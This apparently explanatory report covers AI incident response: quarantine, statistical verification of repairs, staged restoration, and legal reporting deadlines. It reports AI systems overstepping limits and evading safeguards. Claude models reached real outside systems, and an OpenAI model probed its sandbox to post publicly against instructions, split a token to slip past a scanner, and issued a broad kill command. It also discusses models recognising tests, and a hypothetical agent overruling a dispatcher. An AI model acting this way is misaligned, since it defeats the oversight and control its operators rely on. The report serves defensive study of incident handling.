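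Old tasks should not resume automatically on release either. *Faramesh* requires a deferred action to be evaluated again before it can proceed, and the retailer needs the same rule because customers may have cancelled or received their money by another route. The retailer should also release the backlog slowly. Suppose 18,000 requests had built up over three days. If the repair had failed and the agent worked through them all at once, it would send about 360 refunds, worth $28,800, to the wrong accounts, perhaps before the hourly alarm had much effect.

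Agents that depend on the quarantined one can get stuck without being flagged. The Agent Status Protocol deliberately treats a delegated task as waiting, so the server doesn't report the delegating agent as stalled. A returns agent could therefore wait weeks for an answer from the refund agent without raising an alert. Setting an optional maximum duration for each task can expose this. Staff should also check that the returns agent doesn't respond to the delay by sending the same request to another instance of the faulty version.

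Isolating a healthy system is expensive mainly because somebody else has to do its work. For the whole refund service, that costs $3,000 a day, or $42,000 over two weeks. Once an older version has taken over, keeping the suspect version in quarantine requires little more than storage and the owner's attention. The retailer can then investigate the fault for longer, without engineers and managers having to argue over when to restore the service.

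A quarantine can lapse unnoticed if a temporary block on payments expires or a restart restores old settings, and such a lapse can cost more than a quarantine that lasts too long. If a single faulty instance returned to work, it would add about three wrong refunds a day, too few to set off the retailer's alarm, and would misdirect about $28,000 in four months. Attempting a small test payment from each quarantined instance every day would expose the lapse within a day, because the payment service should reject these payments while the quarantine holds.

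### Anthropic's partial release in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

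It did not lift these restrictions together. Anthropic gave the position on 31 August:

| Activity | Condition for resuming | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | A monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Resumed |
| External cyber evaluations | Partners follow rules on isolation, advance checks, explicit limits and live monitoring | Resumed |
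| Most reinforcement learning | A similar monitor in higher-risk environments, adapted so that training does not reward evading it | Resumed |
| Some high-risk environments | A manual review | Paused |
| Other high-risk environments | An updated version of the monitor | Paused |

This is a sensible way to end a broad quarantine because each activity resumes when its own condition is met, so easy cases don't have to wait for hard ones. Anthropic published the conditions but no owners or deadlines, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular environment is overdue.

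The evaluations also resumed because Anthropic had improved the controls around its models, while it was still studying the models. When Anthropic later recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Restarting the evaluations was still defensible, since a company has to test such models somewhere, but their safety depended heavily on the isolation and monitoring. By the retailer's definitions, the evaluations had moved from quarantine to restricted operation.

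Anthropic's first search for affected runs was also incomplete. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that had internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. All four incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner. Quarantining only the runs from the first three incidents would have left that partner's other evaluations running, which is a good reason to isolate whatever the known cases have in common.

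Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, contrasts Anthropic's pauses with OpenAI's broader decision that summer to slow much of its model development. OpenAI kept many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models on hold until it could move them to more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment work first. That order makes sense when only some work can safely be released from hold at a time, because the work released early can help with the rest.

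It is unclear whether Anthropic's remaining environments have returned to use. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was strengthening its reinforcement learning environments at the end of November, but does not mention the ones left on hold in August. The article is about a separate delay of at least six weeks before training the next model, and Anthropic says no incident prompted that delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. These are precautionary holds, since Anthropic had not identified a fault in a particular system.

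Another November measure is closer to a fixed-term quarantine. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety, security and alignment research is still allowed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in each category, and that it alone decides when its longer delay may end. The newsletter accepts that the delay is probably real because Anthropic also disclosed it in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

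The objection also applies to the August pauses, since Anthropic set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. It restarted the external evaluations while an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was still only planned. METR's later agreement gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Its task is to investigate the incidents, and Anthropic has not given it a say in which environments may return.

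## Verifying the repair and restoring service

Responders usually check a software repair by replaying the input that caused the failure. Microsoft warns that this method is unreliable for AI, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day. If the refund agent handles a request correctly on the second attempt, the repair may have worked, or the answer may have changed by chance.

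### Removing the cause

Suppose the engineers find that the agent has been confusing customers with similar names. These customers make about 4% of requests, or 240 a day, and since the update the agent has sent about half of their refunds to the wrong person. Each of several possible repairs could make the wrong refunds disappear from the payment log without fixing the fault.

| Repair | How the cause can survive | What would show that it is gone |
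|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | A new instruction to check names works in short conversations but not in long ones | Correct refunds across many wordings and lengths of conversation |
| Adding a filter | The agent still picks the wrong account, and the filter stops the payment | Correct choices before the filter acts |
| Cutting a permission | The agent still attempts the payment, perhaps by another route | No further attempts in the log; if the permission itself was the fault, failure of the forbidden action by every route |
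| Cleaning data or memory | A copy, a search index or a later note still contains the error | Correct refunds with the clean memory, wrong ones with the old memory, and no remaining copies |
| Retraining | The model has learned the practised cases and still fails on others | Correct refunds on cases that engineers kept out of the training |
| Returning to an earlier version | The fault is older than the update, or lies in memory that both versions share | Success with the earlier version and failure with the later one, on the same requests and memory |

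The Coalition for Secure AI sorts repairs by whether they change the data, the model, its deployment or its output, and tells responders to address the underlying weakness, not only the symptoms. It also lists output filtering as a form of eradication, but a filter alone leaves the cause in place, so the retailer should record it as a containment measure that is still in force.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* separates these jobs by time. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next day they extend the blocks to related variants, and the repair at the source follows over days or weeks. Microsoft treats lists of blocked inputs as a temporary aid, because attackers adapt to them. The refund fault has no attacker, but a list of known customer pairs would still miss the next pair with similar names.

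The engineers can test whether they have the right cause by trying to produce the fault on purpose. Suppose they suspect that the agent issues wrong refunds because the update cut the street addresses from the customer records it reads. They can restore the addresses in the faulty version, changing nothing else, and see whether the wrong refunds stop. Then they can remove the addresses from the earlier version and see whether it starts to mix up customers. If both changes have the expected effect, the missing addresses are very probably the cause. Adding an instruction to "check the name twice" might also stop the wrong refunds, but the engineers would still not know what caused them.

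Sometimes nobody finds a single cause. Microsoft points out that a fault can arise from interactions among training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's input. In that case, the retailer could rely on the filter that rejects any account that did not pay for the order. The filter prevents the harm whatever the cause, but the record should describe the agent as restricted, not repaired.

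### How many clean tests are enough

Because the agent's results vary, testers have to estimate a failure rate. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gets a refund wrong. If the tests are independent, the probability of *n* correct refunds in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run leaves many values of *p* possible, but a large *p* would make such a run very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

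(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to caution surgeons who reported operations without complications. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

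The next table gives exact values for the refund agent.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 1,550 |
| 59 | 5% | 300 |
| 149 | 2% | 120 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 30 |
| 5,990 | 0.05% | 3 |

So 149 clean tests are only just enough to rule out the faulty version's own failure rate. Showing a rate below 0.05% takes 5,990 clean tests, or about one day of copied traffic. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same formula to permissions for coding agents and warns that, after ten clean runs, 25.9% is the highest failure rate the evidence cannot exclude, not the chance that the next action will fail.

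One wrong refund in 5,990 raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.05% to about 0.08%. A test that allows one failure and still shows a rate below 0.05% needs about 9,490 refunds, and the testers have to choose that number in advance. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting agent conversations, notes that the 95% level is only approximate if somebody checks the results after every conversation.

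Suppose the testers plan to test 5,990 refunds, see one failure, and extend the test to 9,490. This gives an agent with a true failure rate of 0.05% a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Testing one attempted repair after another is riskier. If ten versions all have a failure rate of 0.05%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the original test.

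A test that allows no mistakes would also reject most good repairs. Before the fault, the agent got about 0.05% of its refunds wrong, so a fully repaired agent should make about three mistakes in 5,990 decisions. It would make none, and so pass the test, only 5% of the time.

The retailer can avoid this by keeping two counts. The first is of refunds sent by mistake to a customer with a similar name. It allows none of these, because that is the fault it claims to have repaired. The second is of wrong refunds of every kind, and it allows up to six in 6,000 decisions. An agent at its usual failure rate would stay within that limit about 97% of the time. Even with six mistakes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.2%, a tenth of the rate during the fault.

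### Why some clean tests prove less

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. If the testers choose 20 requests at random and run each 300 times, they have 6,000 results, but there is a 44% chance that none of the 20 requests involves a similar name. The agent could then pass every test with the fault still present. If the testers instead ran 6,000 different requests, about 240 would involve similar names.

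Robot trials may also be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world. The survey suggests that when results differ mainly between sites, testing at more sites may be more useful than training more copies of the model.

Rare cases need to be counted separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers can apply the rule of three to separate groups of patients, such as age groups. A day without failures at the retailer includes only 240 requests with similar names, so the upper bound on their failure rate is about 1.25%. That is far below the 50% during the fault, but reaching 0.05% would take 25 days of ordinary traffic without failures. Testers should construct thousands of extra cases with similar names.

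The strength of a clean result also depends on how thoroughly failures were looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harmful events to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the study followed, and for how long. If the retailer's test relies on a monitor that catches 90% of wrong refunds, a clean run of 5,990 puts an upper bound of about 0.056% on the rate of wrong refunds. If the monitor catches only 10% of a new kind of mistake, the upper bound for that mistake is 0.5%.

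The retailer also has to choose how to measure success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. An agent that gets a request right half the time has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. Pass@*k* suits a program that can try several solutions and keep the best. The retailer needs pass^*k* for refunds because every failed attempt sends money to the wrong person.

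### A verification plan

The retailer can combine these points in a plan that the tester writes before seeing any results.

1. Replay the incident. The tester runs the 120 requests that went wrong on one day of the fault, with the original prompts and memory, on both the faulty and the repaired version.
2. Vary it. The tester changes the names, the wording, the length of the conversation and the number of earlier orders, and builds several thousand new cases with similar names. Microsoft also recommends validating repairs across varied inputs.
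3. Test for damage elsewhere. An agent that refuses every refund would pass both of the previous steps. The tester therefore also counts how many legitimate refunds the agent pays, how long it takes and how well it does its other work.
4. Have somebody else judge. A person who did not build the repair decides which refunds are wrong, preferably without knowing which version made them. If software does the judging, the tester plants some known mistakes to see whether it finds them.
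5. Record the exact version. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the model, prompts, tools, memory, checking software, recovery rules and the points at which people step in. Any later change to these ends the approval.

The replay has to include the faulty version because the tester has picked requests that already went wrong. The faulty agent gets each similar name right about half the time, so it would probably get about 60 of the 120 right on a second attempt without any repair. If the tester compared the repaired version with the original incident, those 60 would be counted as an improvement. If the faulty version gets nearly all 120 right, the replay probably lacks whatever triggered the fault, and the tester has to find out what is missing.

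A large number of easy checks can also hide a missing one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadlines, and recommends reporting it separately for each type of requirement. Suppose the plan requires 6,000 checks of account numbers and one check that the agent converts foreign currency correctly. If only the currency check is missing, overall coverage is 99.98%, but coverage for currency is zero. Even full coverage shows only that the checks ran, not that they were good checks.

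Copied traffic is useful here because employees are already handling the real requests by hand. The tester can compare the account the agent proposes with the one the employee paid, then examine every disagreement. Comparing the agent with an older version is a weaker test because both versions may make the same mistake.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by asking each one whether the records it was shown came from tests or real use. Of the 746 records in the collection, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use.

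The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The newest model that Li and colleagues tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The choice of questions and the model that wrote the real-use records both affected the scores, but the scores remained well above chance after the researchers corrected for both.

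The models had to be asked directly, so the scores don't show how often a model thinks about being tested or whether it acts on the thought. A model might behave better because it thinks it is being tested, or worse because it believes nothing it does is real. Claude Mythos 5 may have believed this when it attacked real systems.

The evidence is mixed on how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites OpenAI's training against scheming, which reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan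 and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

A model's written output is an incomplete guide to whether it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of the records from one alignment test. Li and colleagues treat such mentions as a lower bound on recognition, since a model can recognise a test without writing about it. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

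The refund agent has no obvious motive to deceive its testers, and its fault is probably a simple mistake. But it might handle an invented customer called Test User more carefully than a real one. Using copied traffic removes most clues that the agent is being tested, though a simulated payment tool may still respond differently from the real one. The retailer could also use Li and colleagues' method and ask the model to distinguish test records from real ones. If the model can do so easily, the tests need to be more realistic.

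*The Evaluation Differential* recommends claiming no more than a test supports. The retailer would therefore report that the repaired version sent no refunds to customers with similar names in 6,000 copied requests, rather than that "the agent is fixed". The agent still has to show the same behaviour with real payments.

### Returning in stages

The agent should therefore return to service in stages, each testing something the previous one could not. The retailer uses four stages. The copied-traffic stage belongs to the "under verification" state, and the other three belong to "restored under watch".

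| Stage | What the agent may do | Length | Limit on wrong refunds of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic | Decide on copies of live requests, with no payments | 1 day, 6,000 decisions | 6 |
| Small share | Handle 5% of requests, with an employee checking every refund before payment | 2 days, 600 decisions | 2 |
| Restricted tools | Handle all requests, but pay only into the account that paid for the order | 3 days, 18,000 decisions | 16 |
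| Full service | Use all its tools, under closer monitoring | 7 days, 42,000 decisions | 30 |

At its usual failure rate, the agent would exceed any one of these limits less than 4% of the time. The small-share stage is the first in which customers reply to the agent's own messages and the agent adds new notes to its memory. If the fault were still present, it would cause about six wrong refunds a day at this stage instead of 120, and the employee could stop them before payment.

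The retailer has to count the accounts the agent proposed, including those the employee corrected. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* explains that if a reviewer removes the bad actions, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer and only weak evidence of how the agent will behave alone. With the restricted tools, a rejected payment to the wrong account also counts as a wrong refund, even though no money moved.

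Several events send the agent back:

- If it exceeds the limit for its stage, it returns to the previous one. From copied traffic, it returns to repair.
- If it proposes a refund to a customer with a similar name and somebody stops the payment, it returns to repair.
- If such a refund reaches the wrong customer, the incident returns to "declared" and the payment tool goes off.
- If anyone changes the model, instructions or tools, testing starts again with copied traffic.
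- If the monitor or the logs fail, the agent stays where it is, and the time without records does not count.

The mix of tasks can also change, and *Bellman Language Models* advises restarting the count when it does. For example, a clean week in early December may show little about January, when many people return gifts that someone else paid for.

Microsoft recommends a watch period after every stage of remediation, with explicit criteria for ending it, and describes these periods as "standard practice, not optional". It does not suggest lengths or limits, so each organisation has to work them out. The retailer ends its watch over full service only if all of these conditions hold:

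- the agent has run for seven full days, including a weekend, on one unchanged version;
- staff have found no refund that shows the original fault;
- staff have found no more than 30 wrong refunds of any kind;
- somebody outside the repair team has compared a random sample of payments with the orders;
- no complaint about a refund is still waiting for an answer.

The limit of 30 mistakes is based on the number of decisions. At its usual failure rate, the agent would make about 21 mistakes in the week and would exceed 30 only about 2% of the time. If the repair had doubled that rate, the agent would stay within the limit only about 3% of the time. The last three stages take 12 days, which leaves two days for late complaints before the state's 14-day limit.

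A fixed period with a fixed limit on mistakes is a better test than requiring 5,990 correct refunds in a row and restarting the count after every mistake. Although the second test seems stricter, any agent that is sometimes right would eventually pass it, so no such agent could fail it. By a formula in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, an agent with the usual failure rate would need 38,000 decisions on average to pass, or just over six days.

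Seven days may still be too short if the fault takes time to develop. If the agent began to confuse customers only after a month of saving notes about them, a repaired version with an empty memory would look healthy for weeks. The tester can give the agent an old, full memory during the copied-traffic stage to account for this. If that is impossible, the retailer should extend the watch.

### OpenAI's return of a long-horizon model

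OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a real return to service of this kind. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and staff were using it internally under monitoring. The model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

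In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. Because each step could look acceptable on its own, OpenAI decided to monitor whole sequences of actions.

OpenAI made four changes before it restored access. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, where models had been remembering them less well. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has examined it. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

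To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that all the ones they missed were judged low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The published evidence for this decision is thin. OpenAI does not give the number of replays, the share of actions that the monitor caught or missed, or the number of sessions since the model returned to use. Even if 20 replays had produced no serious misses, for example, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious misses would be about 14%. OpenAI also does not say who judged the severity or what result would have kept the model out of use.

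The low-severity rating is debatable in at least one case. To clear some stuck processes, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing, but the incident looks more serious when judged by what the command could have done.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a replayed session may not repeat the original behaviour, because of randomness and because it could not rebuild the situations perfectly. If the monitor flags nothing in a replay, that could therefore mean the model happened not to misbehave that time. The replay also tested whether the monitor catches unwanted actions, not whether the model has stopped attempting them. OpenAI says better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures for that either.

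OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards since the return because the original settings interrupted users too often. It says it is doing this without weakening them. Under the retailer's rules, each adjustment would create a new version and require another replay, but the account does not mention any such replays.

OpenAI may well have better evidence than it published. It also restored only limited internal access, with a monitor that can pause the model, and this step requires less evidence than a public release. By the retailer's definitions, the model is in restricted operation. To judge whether it is ready for wider access, an outsider would need to know at least the number of replays and sessions, the share of unwanted actions the monitor missed, and the conditions under which OpenAI would withdraw the model again.

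## Notifying authorities and affected parties while the response continues

The retailer's time limits allow about 55 days from first suspicion to closure, but some laws on AI incidents require a first report within 24 hours. Reporting therefore has to run alongside the response. Someone other than the incident commander needs to be in charge of it, because the commander is busy stopping the harm.

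### A separate record for each duty

The retailer's basic record of a reporting duty has four states: not assessed, owed, first report sent and finished. A company with several legal deadlines needs more detail, because "finished" can mean either that the company sent every required report or that none was required.

| State | What it means | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | Nobody has compared the facts with the legal definition | A named person's decision, with reasons |
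| Not reportable | The known facts do not fit the definition | New facts, which return it to "not assessed" |
| Due | The company owes a first report | Sending that report, even if it is incomplete |
| Sent | The authority has the first report | An update, a correction or the last required report |
| Supplemented | The authority has at least one update or correction | Another update, or the last required report |
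| Final | The company owes nothing more | Facts that make the last report wrong |

"Not assessed" is the riskiest state, because a deadline may be running without anyone knowing. The retailer allows 12 hours for the assessment, then treats any duty still unassessed as due.

Each duty needs its own record, because one event can fall under several laws. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises companies whose AI systems exceed their limits to check product safety, consumer protection, contract, privacy and cybersecurity rules. The AI laws discussed below probably don't cover the refund agent, since paying refunds is not a high-risk use under EU law and the retailer does not develop frontier models. But a misdirected payment could reveal a customer's details to a stranger, so the retailer needs to assess privacy law separately.

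The retailer should notify affected customers without waiting for its lawyers. If the fault ran for two and a half hours, about 12 of the agent's 625 decisions were wrong, so a message to all 625 customers would needlessly worry about 600 of them. The monitor will have flagged about 17 of the refunds. Staff can trace those in an hour and a half, which should identify 11 of the 12 customers who are missing money. The retailer can write to them the same morning and ask the banks to return the payments. Checking the other 608 refunds takes about 50 hours of staff time, so the last customer may hear a day or two later.

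In its first message, the retailer should tell the customer what happened to their money and when they will get it back, but should not give a cause, because the first explanation is often wrong. The retailer should also notify the supplier of the underlying model, whose other customers may be affected by the same fault.

### What starts a deadline

A legal deadline can start when the harm occurs, when the company becomes aware of it, or when the company has reason to believe its system was responsible. These starting points are weeks apart in some cases, but they are less than four hours apart if the refund fault begins at midnight, the alarm goes off at 2:30 and staff finish tracing ten refunds at 3:20.

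An unconfirmed chronology of a case in Australia illustrates the difference between counting a notification deadline from the event and counting it from awareness. According to it, a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, OpenAI learned of the access in August, and the government was told on 10 September. If these dates are right, the government was told 84 days after the event but only 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew. A 15-day limit counted from the event would have expired on 3 July, before OpenAI knew of the access. Counted from awareness, the limit would have been met only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. The 15-day limit is just an illustration, because the laws below may not cover the case.

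Counting a notification deadline from the event is unfair to a company that could not have known about it, but counting from awareness gives more time to a company that monitors its systems badly. A test of reasonable belief can reduce the delay that occurs when staff have seen enough evidence but nobody wants to draw the conclusion.

### Deadlines in Europe, California and New York

| Duty | Time limit for the first report | What starts it | Applies from |
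|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness, but the report is due immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely | Probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The model's involvement; for deaths and infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion is enough | 2 August 2025 |
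| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Facts that support a reasonable belief; for the 24 hours, discovery of the danger | 1 January 2027 |

The first duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education and essential public services. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition leaves out near misses.

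The 15 days are a maximum. The European Commission's *Article 73*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

The time limit runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so the time limit may start when a hospital learns of an incident, even if the provider has not. Providers should require their customers to report serious incidents to them at once. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the deployer cannot reach the provider within 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer.

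It is less clear what a provider has to be aware of. An event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm, so a provider could argue that it was not aware of one until it suspected its system. It is safer to count the reporting deadline from the first report of serious harm to which the system might have contributed.

For medical devices, and for some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

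In July 2026 the European Union adopted the AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that nobody owes an Article 73 report until those rules apply, although the Omnibus has no article to this effect.

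Even then, the AI Act will cover most older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) adds that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by July 2026, almost a year after it was due.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have not been postponed. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, helps providers meet these duties, and the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

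act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the template's later deadlines as well. The provider sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This could cause a deadlock for a company that, like the retailer, does not close an incident until every reporting duty is finished. If "resolved" meant "closed", the 60 days would never start. The company should use an earlier date, such as the end of the watch period.

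California's SB 53, which covers developers of frontier models, defines four categories of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from loss of control of a model. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception.

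Only this last category can make an event reportable before anyone is hurt, and it is hard to apply. For example, OpenAI's long-horizon model split an access token in two to get past a scanner. It is debatable whether that counts as deceiving the developer and whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version referred to harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027, bring the law closer to California's.

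New York's 72-hour limit remains much shorter than California's 15 days. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The developer may amend its report later. Penalties are small for a large company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

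### Repairing a system that investigators need

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay after reporting an incident, and to take corrective action as part of the investigation. The same paragraph forbids the provider from altering the system during the investigation in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. An engineer who repairs the only copy of the system before then may therefore break this rule while taking the required corrective action.

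The restriction requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to get their permission. It applies only to investigations that alter the system, so it should not prevent a company from switching off a dangerous tool. Because it appears in a paragraph about what happens after a report, a provider could argue that it is free to change the system before reporting. Doing so would defeat the purpose of the rule and would be hard to justify to a regulator.

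A preserved copy and a quarantined version remove most of the conflict. If the refund agent were subject to this rule, the engineers could run their test of the missing street addresses on a second copy while the original stayed in quarantine with its memory, settings and logs. They could then build the repair as a new version and put it into service without altering the evidence.

A copy may not include everything the faulty agent depended on, such as a model that its supplier has since updated or a customer database that changes every hour. The company should ask the supplier to keep the old model, and should itself save the relevant part of the database. If it can't preserve something, it should inform the authority before changing it. The first report is a convenient place to do this, along with a dated list of what the company has already changed to stop the harm and what it plans to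 change next.

### A calendar for one serious incident

Suppose a frontier developer sells an agent that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service in an EU country. This is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Because the developer made both the model and the agent, under the Omnibus it reports to the AI Office instead of the national authority. Suppose also that New York's law covers incidents abroad, which the developer's lawyers would need to confirm.

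On 6 March 2028, a dispatcher marks a stroke patient's call as urgent. The agent lowers the call's priority again, even after the dispatcher orders it to stop making changes. The ambulance arrives late, and the patient suffers serious harm.

| Date in March 2028 | What happens | EU duty | New York duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The ambulance service learns of the harm and suspects the agent | The 15 days start and end on 22 March | Not assessed |
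| 8 | The service switches the agent off and tells the developer, which preserves a copy | Due | Not assessed |
| 9, 15:00 | Logs show that the agent overruled the dispatcher | A link is now reasonably likely, so the report is due immediately | The 72 hours start and end at 15:00 on 12 March |
| 9, 20:00 | The developer files both first reports: one patient, first known failure on 6 March, cause unknown | Sent | Sent |
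| 14 | The patient dies | The 10-day limit for a death now applies | The report needs an update |
| 15 | The developer reports the death | Supplemented | Supplemented |
| 20 | A wider search of the logs finds two more patients and a first failure on 27 February; the developer corrects both reports | Supplemented | Supplemented |

If other ambulance services were still using the same version on 9 March, the developer would probably also have to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours, because more patients could die.

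The death makes the European deadline harder to work out. Under Article 73, the 10 days run from awareness of the serious incident. If that means the harm reported on 7 March, the period ends on 17 March, three days after the patient died. If the death is a new serious incident, it ends on 24 March. Reporting the day after the death meets both deadlines. If the patient had died on 19 March, the stricter reading would have been impossible to comply with because the deadline would already have passed, which is a good argument against that reading.

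The correction of 20 March should leave the original report intact and state what was wrong in it, what the developer now believes and when it found out. The date of discovery matters because the deadlines in both laws depend on what the developer knew. A first failure on 27 February doesn't make the original report late, because nobody noticed the failure at the time. But if an engineer had seen the agent overrule a dispatcher on 1 March and told nobody, the developer might have missed both deadlines.

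Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, but sets no deadline for the second. The developer should therefore set its own deadline and tell the AI Office. The developer may also have to report under Article 55, which sets explicit deadlines for follow-up reports.

### A proposal for national-security incidents

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much stricter arrangement for the United States. A developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system to the public. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risks, such as major cyberattacks or biological weapons. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm.

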